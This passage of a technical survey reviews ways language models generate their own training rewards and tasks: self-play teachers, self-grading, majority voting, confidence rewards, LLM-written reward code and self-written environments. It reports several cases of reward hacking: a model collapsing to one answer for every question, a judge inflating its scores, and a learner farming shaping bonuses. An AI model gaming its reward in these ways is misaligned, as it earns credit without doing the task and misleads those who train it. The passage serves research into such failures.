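*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) took the more compute-intensive approach of training the solver and measuring its improvement. The system, SOAR, uses two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, as teacher and student. The aim was to help the student with problems so hard that ordinary RL had almost no successes to learn from.

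To find such problems, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question in three collections of competition maths and kept the questions that the model never got right. This left 719 problems from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench. They used half of each set for training and half for testing. The teacher never saw these problems. Its prompt named only broad topics such as algebra and geometry, and it had to write both the questions and the answers, with no check on whether the answers were right.

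Each step of the teacher's training works as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 problems, which the software divides into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the current student train on the problems for ten RL steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the real hard problems from the training half.
4. The teacher's reward for a set is the average change in accuracy on those hard problems.

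For a set X, the reward is

R(X) = accuracy after training on X − accuracy before training on X.

All 64 problems in a set get the same reward, even if only a few of them helped. SOAR normally discards the trained copies of the student. But when the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01, a student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point, and the teacher then has to find problems that help this stronger student. This threshold is less than one extra correct answer out of 64, so SOAR averages over several students. No run replaced the starting student more than four times.

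Sundaram and colleagues then trained a new student on the real hard problems and the 128 to 256 problems that had led to promotions in a run. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the student solved at least once in 32 attempts. The untrained scores aren't zero because a model that fails 128 times can still succeed on a later attempt.

| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
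| None | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Hard problems and questions from a pass-rate teacher | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Hard problems and SOAR's questions | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6–12.0 |
| Hard problems and 128 human-written MATH questions | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| Hard problems and all 6,750 MATH training questions | 22.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

SOAR's questions nearly doubled the MATH score compared with training on the hard problems alone. Training on the hard problems alone with four times as many attempts per problem raised the score only to 12.4, so extra sampling didn't explain the result. The questions also helped on OlympiadBench, which wasn't used to train the teacher. The students remained weak, with their success rate on a single attempt at a hard MATH problem rising from 0.5% to only 1.7%.

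The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems. A model can apparently learn to write useful practice questions without learning to solve the hard problems they prepare a student for. The untrained model also wrote some question sets that worked well, so training mainly made good sets more common.

### Measured progress against pass rates

The pass-rate teacher in the table used Absolute Zero's rule with 32 attempts per question, and was otherwise trained as in SOAR. (Sundaram and colleagues summarise this reward as favouring a pass rate of about 50%, but the formula in the paper is 1 − p.) Because the teacher wrote its own answers, a "pass" meant only that the student's answer matched the teacher's.

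The pass-rate teachers learned to write much less varied questions. A set of 128 questions contained an estimated 10.8 distinct ideas when written by the pass-rate teachers, compared with 32.0 and 34.7 for SOAR's teachers and 34.9 for the untrained model. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 55.5% of the pass-rate teachers' answers correct, compared with 36.5% for SOAR's teachers. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied and coherent questions matter more than correct answers for a student that is stuck.

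That conclusion may not extend to stronger students or longer training. One SOAR question asked for "the value of x" in a formula for f(x) without giving an equation to solve, and listed the answer as 2. Such a question might still prompt a weak model to practise algebra during a short run, but it can't teach the model which answers are right.

The advantage over the pass-rate teacher is also uncertain. There were only three pass-rate teachers, and one produced questions that led to little or no progress on any dataset. This lowered the average and made the results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points on MATH. The other two teachers sometimes worked well. The experiment is better evidence that the pass-rate reward was unreliable than that it was always worse.

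Each SOAR run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. A full run of 200 steps requires 3,200 short student training runs. For MATH, 128 human-written questions chosen at random gave a better result with almost no compute. SOAR would be more useful in a subject where easier questions don't already exist, but it still needs a set of hard problems with trusted answers to measure progress.

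### Estimating progress without training

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the trial training runs with a calculation. For each new task, it computes the gradient g, which shows how the solver's weights would change if the solver trained on a correct answer. It also computes the gradient g_ref for solutions to a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the new task would reduce the solver's error on the reference problems by approximately

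η × (g · g_ref).

The dot product is positive when the two changes point in similar directions. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Using the cosine prevents a task from scoring well just because its gradient is large. A task of guessing coin flips would probably score close to zero, since there is no reason learning to say "heads" should help with the reference problems.

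The main test used Absolute Zero's coding tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model and 32 maths problems as the reference. Averaged over three runs, CompassPlay scored 58.4 on coding and 50.4 on maths, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 for Absolute Zero's pass-rate reward. A single run with no proposer training scored 55.0 and 48.0, so the pass-rate reward helped with coding but not with maths. CompassPlay used 95 GPU-hours and Absolute Zero used 71. At 69 GPU-hours each, CompassPlay led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on maths.

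The same experiments included a version of SOAR, which used 109 GPU-hours and produced a model that scored below the starting model on both coding and maths. This was one run of 20 steps with several changes to the original method, so it isn't a fair test of how well SOAR can work. It does show why an estimate that needs less compute is attractive, because each step required 16 separate training runs and produced at most four different rewards for 256 tasks. CompassPlay gives each eligible task its own score.

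A second experiment used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each new theorem was based on one that the solver had already proved, and that proof served as the reference. This removed the need for outside solutions, but the proposer could see the original theorem and mostly learned to copy it. Multiplying the reward by a measure of the new theorem's difference from the original almost eliminated the copying. With this change, CompassPlay needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to match the final result of a 1 − p reward. After all 150 rounds its lead was small, with 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems proved, compared with 2,010 for the 1 − p reward.

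## Models that judge their own answers

R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct because it has no program that could supply the correct answer. No such program exists for travel advice, short stories or unsolved maths problems either. A model can instead produce a reward for its own attempts by grading them, counting how often they agree, or measuring its confidence as it wrote them. Each method has raised benchmark scores, but each can also reward something other than a good answer.

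### Grading its own responses

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on responses that it had graded itself. They first taught it to follow instructions from 3,200 human-written examples, and to grade from 1,630 examples whose scores agreed with human rankings. Each later round had five steps:

1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts.
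2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. It grades each response three times on a five-point scale, and the software averages the scores.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair.
5. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. For a prompt x with preferred response y₁ and rejected response y₂, it minimises

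−log σ(β [log π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Response length (round 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (human-based examples only) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
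| Round 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Round 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The model became a slightly better grader without any new grading examples, which raised the prospect that better grading and better responses could keep improving each other. But most of its gain in grading skill came from the examples based on human rankings, which had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-graded rounds added only three more points.

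The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgements, and language models tend to prefer longer responses, so some of the gain may be due to length. However, the researchers' own blind ratings on 50 prompts showed the same trend. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between rounds 1 and 3. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor results in maths as a general weakness of the earlier methods, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

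*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to keep improving the judge. The same model also acts as a meta-judge, which compares two of its own judgements of a response and picks the more accurate one. These choices become preference pairs for training the judge. Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without the meta-judge. Both versions corrected for the judge's preference for long responses.

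The meta-judge also became biased toward higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. The researchers trained the judge in only the first two rounds. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a similar self-training method and a baseline that used a language model as judge both performed worse in the third round, possibly because every round used the same prompts.

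### Rewarding the most common answer

Maths problems allow a simpler method, because software can compare final answers. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples many answers to a question and gives a reward of 1 to each one that matches the most common answer. It needs no answer key, so a model can even train on the test questions.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of attempts, and its wrong answers vary. On a second question, it gives the right answer in 30% of attempts, one particular wrong answer in 50%, and various other wrong answers in the rest. In ten typical attempts at the first question, the correct answer wins the vote with six. GRPO then gives each correct attempt an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong attempt −1.22, the same as with a real verifier.

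On the second question, the five attempts with the popular wrong answer each get an advantage of +1.00, while the three correct attempts get −1.00. With a real verifier, the correct attempts would have gotten +1.53 and all the others −0.65.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when this repeats. If the majority answer has probability p, and training on that vote continued until it had no further effect, the new probability would be

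p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The odds of the majority answer are therefore multiplied by e^(1/β) each time. The table uses a factor of 2 for simplicity and assumes that the likeliest answer always wins the vote.

| Round | Question 1: right answer | Question 2: popular wrong answer | Question 2: right answer |
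|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 12% |
| 3 | 92% | 89% | 7% |
| 4 | 96% | 94% | 4% |
| 5 | 98% | 97% | 2% |

Real training takes a smaller step after each vote. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1, provided that the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Early in training, the most likely answer can lose a vote by chance. With ten attempts at the second question, the right answer would initially beat the popular wrong one about 18% of the time, but this becomes rarer as the wrong answer becomes more likely.

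On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy would rise from 45% to nearly 50%, even though the model would almost never get half the questions right anymore. Majority voting raises average accuracy when the model's most common answer is right often enough, but the average can hide questions on which the model has become confidently wrong.

### Rewarding confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities can also supply a reward. The simplest reward is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Another is the average logarithm of those probabilities. Others favor low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, or high self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely.

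None of these measures needs a final answer that software can compare, but a model can raise each one without reasoning better. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a total probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has 0.00003. Rewarding total probability therefore favours short responses. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but favours repetitive responses, because a phrase becomes very predictable once the model has repeated it a few times.

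He et al. saw both problems when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. Rewarding total probability made the answers too short, and the two entropy-based rewards produced repetitive text. Training with self-certainty or majority voting deteriorated more slowly.

They also rewarded the model for confidence on 25 maths problems, training on one problem at a time. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and its confidence grew. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On a single problem, rewarding confidence therefore has much the same effect as majority voting, usually strengthening the model's existing preference.

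### How long the gains last

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested majority voting over longer runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 questions at a time, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on separate competition problems. Accuracy peaked at roughly double the starting model's. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak reached by training with true answers.

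The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. With the majority-vote reward, accuracy on the test problems rose for about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving the model. During the collapse, the majority-vote reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

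A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward without solving any problems. This is worse than the two-question example, where each question kept its own most common answer. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that harder problems speed up the collapse into a single answer because repeating one answer is easier than learning to solve them.

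Three changes helped:

- **Stopping early:** a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of DAPO, was enough to show when accuracy had peaked.
- **Fixing the labels:** using majority votes from the original model kept training stable and gave similar performance, since the model could no longer change the labels by changing its own answers.
- **Using easier problems:** training on the easiest third of DAPO considerably delayed the collapse, even when the researchers chose that third by how often the model agreed with itself.

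He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, number of attempts and penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every run eventually deteriorated, and even a run with the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Similarly, *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Zero's accuracy peaked in round 4 of a 15-round run.

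Small training sets were an exception. Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistently saw it with 512 or more. With few problems, the model's attempts at each problem soon all give the same answer, and training effectively stops. The model also stays closer to its starting point. This makes majority voting safer for adapting a model to a small test than for long training on new problems.

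Other changes make it harder to earn a reward just by being consistent. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer both the original question and a rephrased version, and uses the votes on both. In experiments with three Qwen models, its votes stayed accurate while the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that admitting only tasks whose code ran and gave repeatable output kept self-play stable, even with a reward for agreement.

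Asking the model to check each answer can also work better than rewarding its confidence, at least when checking is easy. For example, He and colleagues used Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. Around training step 200, the model's judgements became less accurate as it learned to exploit its own checker. They then recovered, and the number of correct solutions kept rising throughout. A version already trained to follow instructions went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to solving more than 80%. The base model improved with only one of the two checking prompts tested.

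### Why training on wrong answers can help

Training a model on its own majority votes can make it more accurate than those votes were. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote accuracy on a 500-problem maths test from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even the model's single attempts were right more often than its original votes. Training could not have produced these gains if it had only strengthened the model's favourite answer to each question.

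Practice on one problem must therefore affect the answers to others. He and colleagues tested an extreme case with 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. After the first 100 steps, none of the votes during training matched the true answers, yet the model improved on two separate competition tests.

Wilson and colleagues explain this by pointing out that all the questions in a batch change the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Correct votes push the weights partly in a shared direction, so their effects add up, while the effects of wrong votes mostly cancel out if they push in unrelated directions.

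To test this, they measured the cosine between the expected update and the one from true answers, where 1 again means the same direction. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% by that rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. The errors in majority votes behaved like random ones, and the cosine was also about 1.

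Similar updates at the start did not lead to equally good models. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on the 500-problem test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with rewards based on the true answers. Errors also built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The cancellation explains why early training can work so well despite wrong votes, but a 20-step run provides little evidence about the later collapses.

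These training experiments all used Qwen models, which can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness (Shao and colleagues, 2025, cited by Wilson and colleagues). One possible explanation for early gains from self-generated rewards, mentioned by He and colleagues, is that the model learns to present its answers in the expected format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the training process rather than from information in the reward.

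A Qwen model's higher score after self-rewarded training doesn't show that its votes or grades identified good answers. Training the same model with random rewards would give a better baseline, and repeating the experiment with another model family would test whether the result generalizes. He et al. found large differences between models. With majority voting, reward accuracy fell to almost zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a further-trained Qwen model.

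### Rewards for open-ended tasks

Voting doesn't work for essays or advice, because two good responses rarely match. A model can grade these responses instead, but the results depend heavily on the rubric, the written list of scoring criteria. Before Yuan and colleagues trained their model to grade, it agreed with 65.1% of human rankings when it used a rubric that added a point for each criterion met. It agreed with only 26.6% when the rubric had it choose one of five levels of quality, perhaps because it gave many responses the same score.

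A separately trained judge isn't always better than the model itself. In the first round of the meta-rewarding experiment, replacing the model's own grades with those of a 34-billion-parameter reward model lowered the win rate from 27.9% to 24.6%. Wilson and colleagues found that another reward model's errors pushed the weights in the same direction far more than errors in majority votes did, so larger batches would not average them out. The overall effect at the start was small (a cosine of 0.98). *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver, and all three evolve together.

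Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid scoring responses at all. A Proposer writes a request and a short hint, and a Generator responds to the request without seeing the hint. The software then measures how much less likely that same response becomes when the Generator does see the hint:

δ = average over tokens of [log-probability without the hint − log-probability with the hint].

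If a hint lowers the probability of every token from 0.5 to 0.4, δ is log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. The Proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests, which encourages it to find requests where a hint makes a large difference. The Generator then writes one response with the hint and one without, and trains with DPO to prefer the first.

For this last step, G-Zero keeps only the half of the pairs with the smallest δ. A very large shift may mean the hint gave away the answer, or led to a response too unlike the Generator's usual ones to learn from safely. Advice and writing made up nearly half of the pairs kept in Qwen's first round, while maths and code made up less than a fifth.

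The table shows percentage scores after two rounds, with R-Zero for comparison. AlpacaEval tests chat responses, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AIME is a US maths competition. The IFEval column averages its four measures.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 8.9 | 52.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| with R-Zero | 8.0 | 48.0 | 14.9 | 13.3 |
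| with G-Zero | 8.5 | 54.0 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 24.1 | 67.2 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| with R-Zero | 21.7 | 64.8 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| with G-Zero | 27.9 | 68.0 | 6.8 | 0.6 |

R-Zero improved Qwen's maths but weakened its other abilities, and it made Llama slightly worse on every test. G-Zero's gains were mostly small, but they covered more abilities and appeared in both model families. The main exception was Qwen's chat score, which fell slightly. The largest chat gain, Llama's 3.7 points, still depends on the judgement of another language model, a larger Qwen that scored the AlpacaEval responses.

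G-Zero also can't measure whether a hint improved a response. A hint to write in French would change nearly every word, and a false hint could produce a worse response that DPO would then treat as the better one. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method improves the Generator, but this guarantee is useful only if hints usually improve responses. The published tests stop after two rounds, before the point where R-Zero's accuracy peaked in the longer run.

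## Reward functions written as code

A model can write a program that scores every attempt at a task, instead of judging each attempt itself. People can read the program, and it gives consistent scores and takes almost no compute to run. However, it can only measure what code can access, such as a robot's position or the text of an answer. The approach developed in robotics, where researchers had long written reward functions by hand.

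### A shaped reward and how to exploit it

Suppose a learner has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. If only the goal earns a reward, a beginner that moves at random may never reach it and so has nothing to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. This function pays 1 for the goal and a bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key:

```python
def reward(event, reached_goal):
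    r = 1.0 if reached_goal else 0.0
    if event == "picked up key":
        r += 0.2
    return r
```

A learner that goes straight to the goal earns 1.2. But a learner that keeps picking up the key and dropping it earns 0.2 every two steps, or 10 in 100 steps, without ever opening the door. Other ways of paying the bonus avoid this:

| Bonus for the key | Total for reaching the goal | Total for 100 steps of picking up and dropping the key |
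|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 every time | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 the first time only | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, taken back when the learner drops the key or the episode ends | 1.0 | 0 |

The last row uses potential-based shaping. Each state s has a value Φ(s), here 0.2 while the learner holds the key and 0 otherwise. A move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less (the table uses γ = 1). These extras cancel out over an episode, so they guide the learner without changing which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most shaping in practice uses improvised bonuses that lack this guarantee.

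### How Eureka searches for a reward

Finding good bonuses by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 do this work for simulated robots. A run of their system goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can observe. It doesn't see any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions, each of which also reports the separate components of the total.
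3. The software trains a robot controller with each function that runs without errors.
4. A fixed success measure scores the controllers, and the software keeps the reward function that produced the best one.
5. GPT-4 receives this function and a record of how its components and the success measure changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues did five runs of five rounds each per task, which produced up to 400 reward functions for each task. The training record gives GPT-4 more information than a final score would. For instance, if one component of the reward hardly changes, the controller isn't learning from it, and GPT-4 can rescale or remove it. When GPT-4 wasn't given the component values, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

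The full test covered 29 tasks and ten robots, from balancing a pole on a cart to throwing objects between two robotic hands. Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on 24 tasks (83%). The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the success measure alone and 1 is the result with the human-written reward. The training settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which makes Eureka's results more impressive.

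Each run took less than a day on eight A100 GPUs, or less than 192 GPU-hours. Training so many controllers took so little compute because they were small neural networks, not language models. The one for a running humanoid, for example, turns 108 numbers into 21 motor commands. GPT-4 designed the rewards, but its weights never changed, so training a better controller did not make it a better designer.

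### Why Eureka needed a success measure

Eureka can't compare reward functions by the rewards they give, because each function has its own scale. The key bonus that is given every time would look excellent, since a learner can get 10 from it. Ma and colleagues therefore used success measures that came with the tasks. The measure for opening a cabinet checks whether the door has moved past a certain point, and the one for running tracks progress at each step.

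These measures could even override a mistaken instruction. In its official description, the DoorOpenInward task is to close an open door, but its success measure requires the handles to be far apart, which suggests an open door. In Eureka's search, a reward for opening the door would score higher than one that followed the description.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied less on automatic search. GPT-4 wrote a reward from a one-sentence goal and an expert-written summary of the environment. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained with these rewards learned about as well as, or better than, policies trained with expert-written rewards. The success rates in this comparison still came from measures built into the tasks.

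### From rewards to terrains

In *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the reward fixed and had GPT-4o write the terrain instead. Their system, Eurekaverse, teaches parkour to a four-legged robot. Each terrain is a Python program that sets the height of the ground and places eight goals.

In each of five rounds, eight copies of the controller train on different sets of terrains. The software tests every copy on all the terrains generated so far and usually continues from the best one. GPT-4o then writes a variation of each terrain that this copy trained on, given the copy's success rates and other statistics. A full run takes about 24 hours on eight GPUs and costs around $15 in API fees.

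On 20 types of obstacle course that GPT-4o had never seen, the final controller reached nearly two more goals on average than one trained on courses designed by people. It did almost as well as a controller trained directly on the test courses. It also worked on a real robot, which climbed boxes more than 50 cm high and jumped gaps of up to 75 cm.

Adapting the terrains to the controller was important. When GPT-4o was told only to make them harder each round, the controller improved at first, then got worse as the terrains became too difficult. Training only on the first or last set of terrains also gave worse results. People still supplied the reward, an example terrain and the test courses.

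*EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) found a similar benefit in Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. In four calls, GPT-4 chose settings such as the terrain and starting items to help a small agent practise its weakest skills. The agent scored 32.2%, compared with 26.4% after the same amount of extra practice in the original game. The researchers tested the agent in the original game, so GPT-4 couldn't raise its score by making the test easier.

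### How well the method has held up

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares Eureka and five later methods, giving each the same training budget. REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped. One was keeping the controller from the point in training when its reward peaked.

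Extra rounds also helped less and less. Most of the functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. Even first drafts can lack variety. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) shows two of Eureka's first-round rewards for a running robot that use different variable names but the same logic.

In grid worlds, Wang and colleagues found that rewards generated in a single attempt can do harm. On a lava-avoidance task, such rewards from Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%. Some gave bonuses repeatedly, as in the key example, and others were based on a misreading of the environment's interface. Revising the rewards after short training runs raised the success rate to 54.4%. On a harder key-and-door task, agents trained with revised rewards succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% without shaping.

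However, much of the benefit seems to have come from telling the model about common mistakes. Wang and colleagues gave the same warnings to models that wrote only one reward, and tested Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two tasks. After correcting for the number of tests, none of the six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision. Writing several rewards and picking the best was also competitive with revision. In Eureka, by contrast, two rounds of 16 rewards beat 32 first attempts, though the models and tasks were very different.

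### Reward code for language models

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) used a loop like Eureka's to train a language model. Over five rounds, Kimi K2, a large open model, wrote 50 reward functions for training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. Each function got its own run of 500 GRPO steps, and Kimi K2 saw a ranking of the results before the next round. Every run also used three human-written rewards, two that checked the format and one that compared the answer with the known solution.

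With the human-written rewards alone, the model solved 43.8% of the test questions. Adding the best generated function raised this to 64.9%, and adding a combination of five raised it to 66.0%. The best function counts the lines of reasoning and gives the full bonus for three or more, without checking the answer. Three lines of nonsense would get the same bonus, so the function would be useless without the human-written answer check. The trained model wrote about six lines on average, and more when it was right than when it was wrong, so it wasn't just writing the minimum.

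The typical generated reward was much less useful. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the rewards by F1, which tracks accuracy here. The first ten averaged 0.596 and the last ten 0.632, compared with 0.609 for the human-written rewards alone. Three of the 50 ruined training, leaving accuracy below 10%. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many rewards and keeping the good ones. Ahmadi and colleagues picked them using the test questions, which inflates the final score, but probably by much less than the 22-point gain.

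The whole search took about 40 hours on one consumer GPU. The compute needed would grow quickly with a larger model, because every candidate reward requires its own training run. Trying hundreds of rewards, as Eureka did, is much less practical when the learner is a frontier language model.

Other systems write checkers for different kinds of task. In *RLAR* (2026), an agent writes code that runs tests on a program or compares a translation with a reference. For creative tasks, it downloads an existing reward model instead. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with outputs that already have labels, such as correct or incorrect, which play the same role as Eureka's success measure. A language model proposes small Python checks, and a search looks for a small set that together reproduces the labels. The resulting set scored up to 55 F1 points higher than the model's first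 drafts.

### How well frontier models write checkers

An agent's task often has many correct solutions, and a good checker must accept all of them. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested this on 222 tasks involving tool calls, changes to simulated databases and apps, and software repairs. Each of 19 models saw what a solver would see and wrote a checker, which then had to judge hidden solutions. The score is

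share of valid solutions accepted + share of invalid solutions rejected − 100,

with both shares in per cent. A checker that accepts or rejects everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
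| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 22.2 |

All 19 models were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. One such checker's list of permitted tools left out a harmless database query. The model's own tests didn't catch this because its sample solution never used the query.

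In GRPO training, a checker that rejects everything only wastes computing time, which is less harmful than accepting some valid solutions and training the policy to avoid the rest. Human-written checkers have problems too. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because of defects in the source material, and in 35 of these the grading software counted skipped tests as passes.

### Goals without an agreed measure

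When no success measure exists, people can judge the results. Xie and colleagues did this for six robot movements, such as backflips and waving a leg. To teach a humanoid to run more naturally, Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's automatic feedback with a person's written comments. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the new gait, although it was slower. But someone has to watch the robot and write comments in every round.

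A model that can interpret images can take over some of this work. *RDA* (2026) uses GPT-5 to watch the robot's attempts and judge which parts of the task it has completed. An improved version of this method ranked second overall in the *Bird's-Eye View* comparison. Its search did not use the benchmark scores, but people had chosen its settings using those scores on four of the 21 tasks.

Visual judgement works best when success is easy to see. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of the trained robots. Their ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involve helping a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight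 of 300 kg. The benchmark's own rewards were also exploitable. A simple script that made a humanoid hop backwards scored about as well as some trained policies.

The two raters agreed less about whether a movement looked natural (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83). Raters would probably also disagree about whether an essay is persuasive or a research idea is promising. Code can check an essay's length or the accuracy of its quotations, but a person or another model has to score its persuasiveness. A search like Eureka's would then find whatever that judge rates highly, including essays it rates highly by mistake.

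## Whole environments written by the model that trains in them

A model that writes a whole environment supplies the situations and rules of a task as well as the reward function that scores attempts at it. It can write the environment as a program that generates as many problems as training needs. Absolute Zero's model had to write new code for nearly every puzzle. In EvoEnv, which Shi and colleagues published in May 2026, the model writes a program once and then practises on many different problems from it.

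Reuse makes careful checking worthwhile, because one check covers every problem the program will generate. However, a single bug can spoil all of those problems. The training software can measure how hard an environment is for the current model and retire it when it becomes too easy.

An EvoEnv environment is a Python class with four routines. The sampler draws the details of a new problem, the oracle computes a reference answer, the renderer turns the problem into a written question, and the scorer marks the solver's response. For a random seed σ and a difficulty δ,

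(z, a) = G(σ, δ), x = Π(z), reward = S(y, z, a).

Here G combines the sampler and the oracle, z is the problem, a is the reference answer, x is the question the solver reads, and y is the solver's response. The code stays fixed once the environment enters the training pool, so later weight updates can change y but not the answer key. With majority voting, each update can change both.

### Why a model can write tasks that it can't do

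Such an environment is useful only if the solver can't already do the task. Shi and colleagues argue that a model can often write such tasks, because writing code for a task is easier than doing the task in words. This asymmetry takes two forms.

Sometimes a short program can solve a problem that takes too many steps to work through reliably in words. One of EvoEnv's starting environments asks which items to pack to get the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Dynamic programming solves this by filling in a table of smaller problems. If best(i, w) is the greatest value possible with the first i items and a limit of w, then

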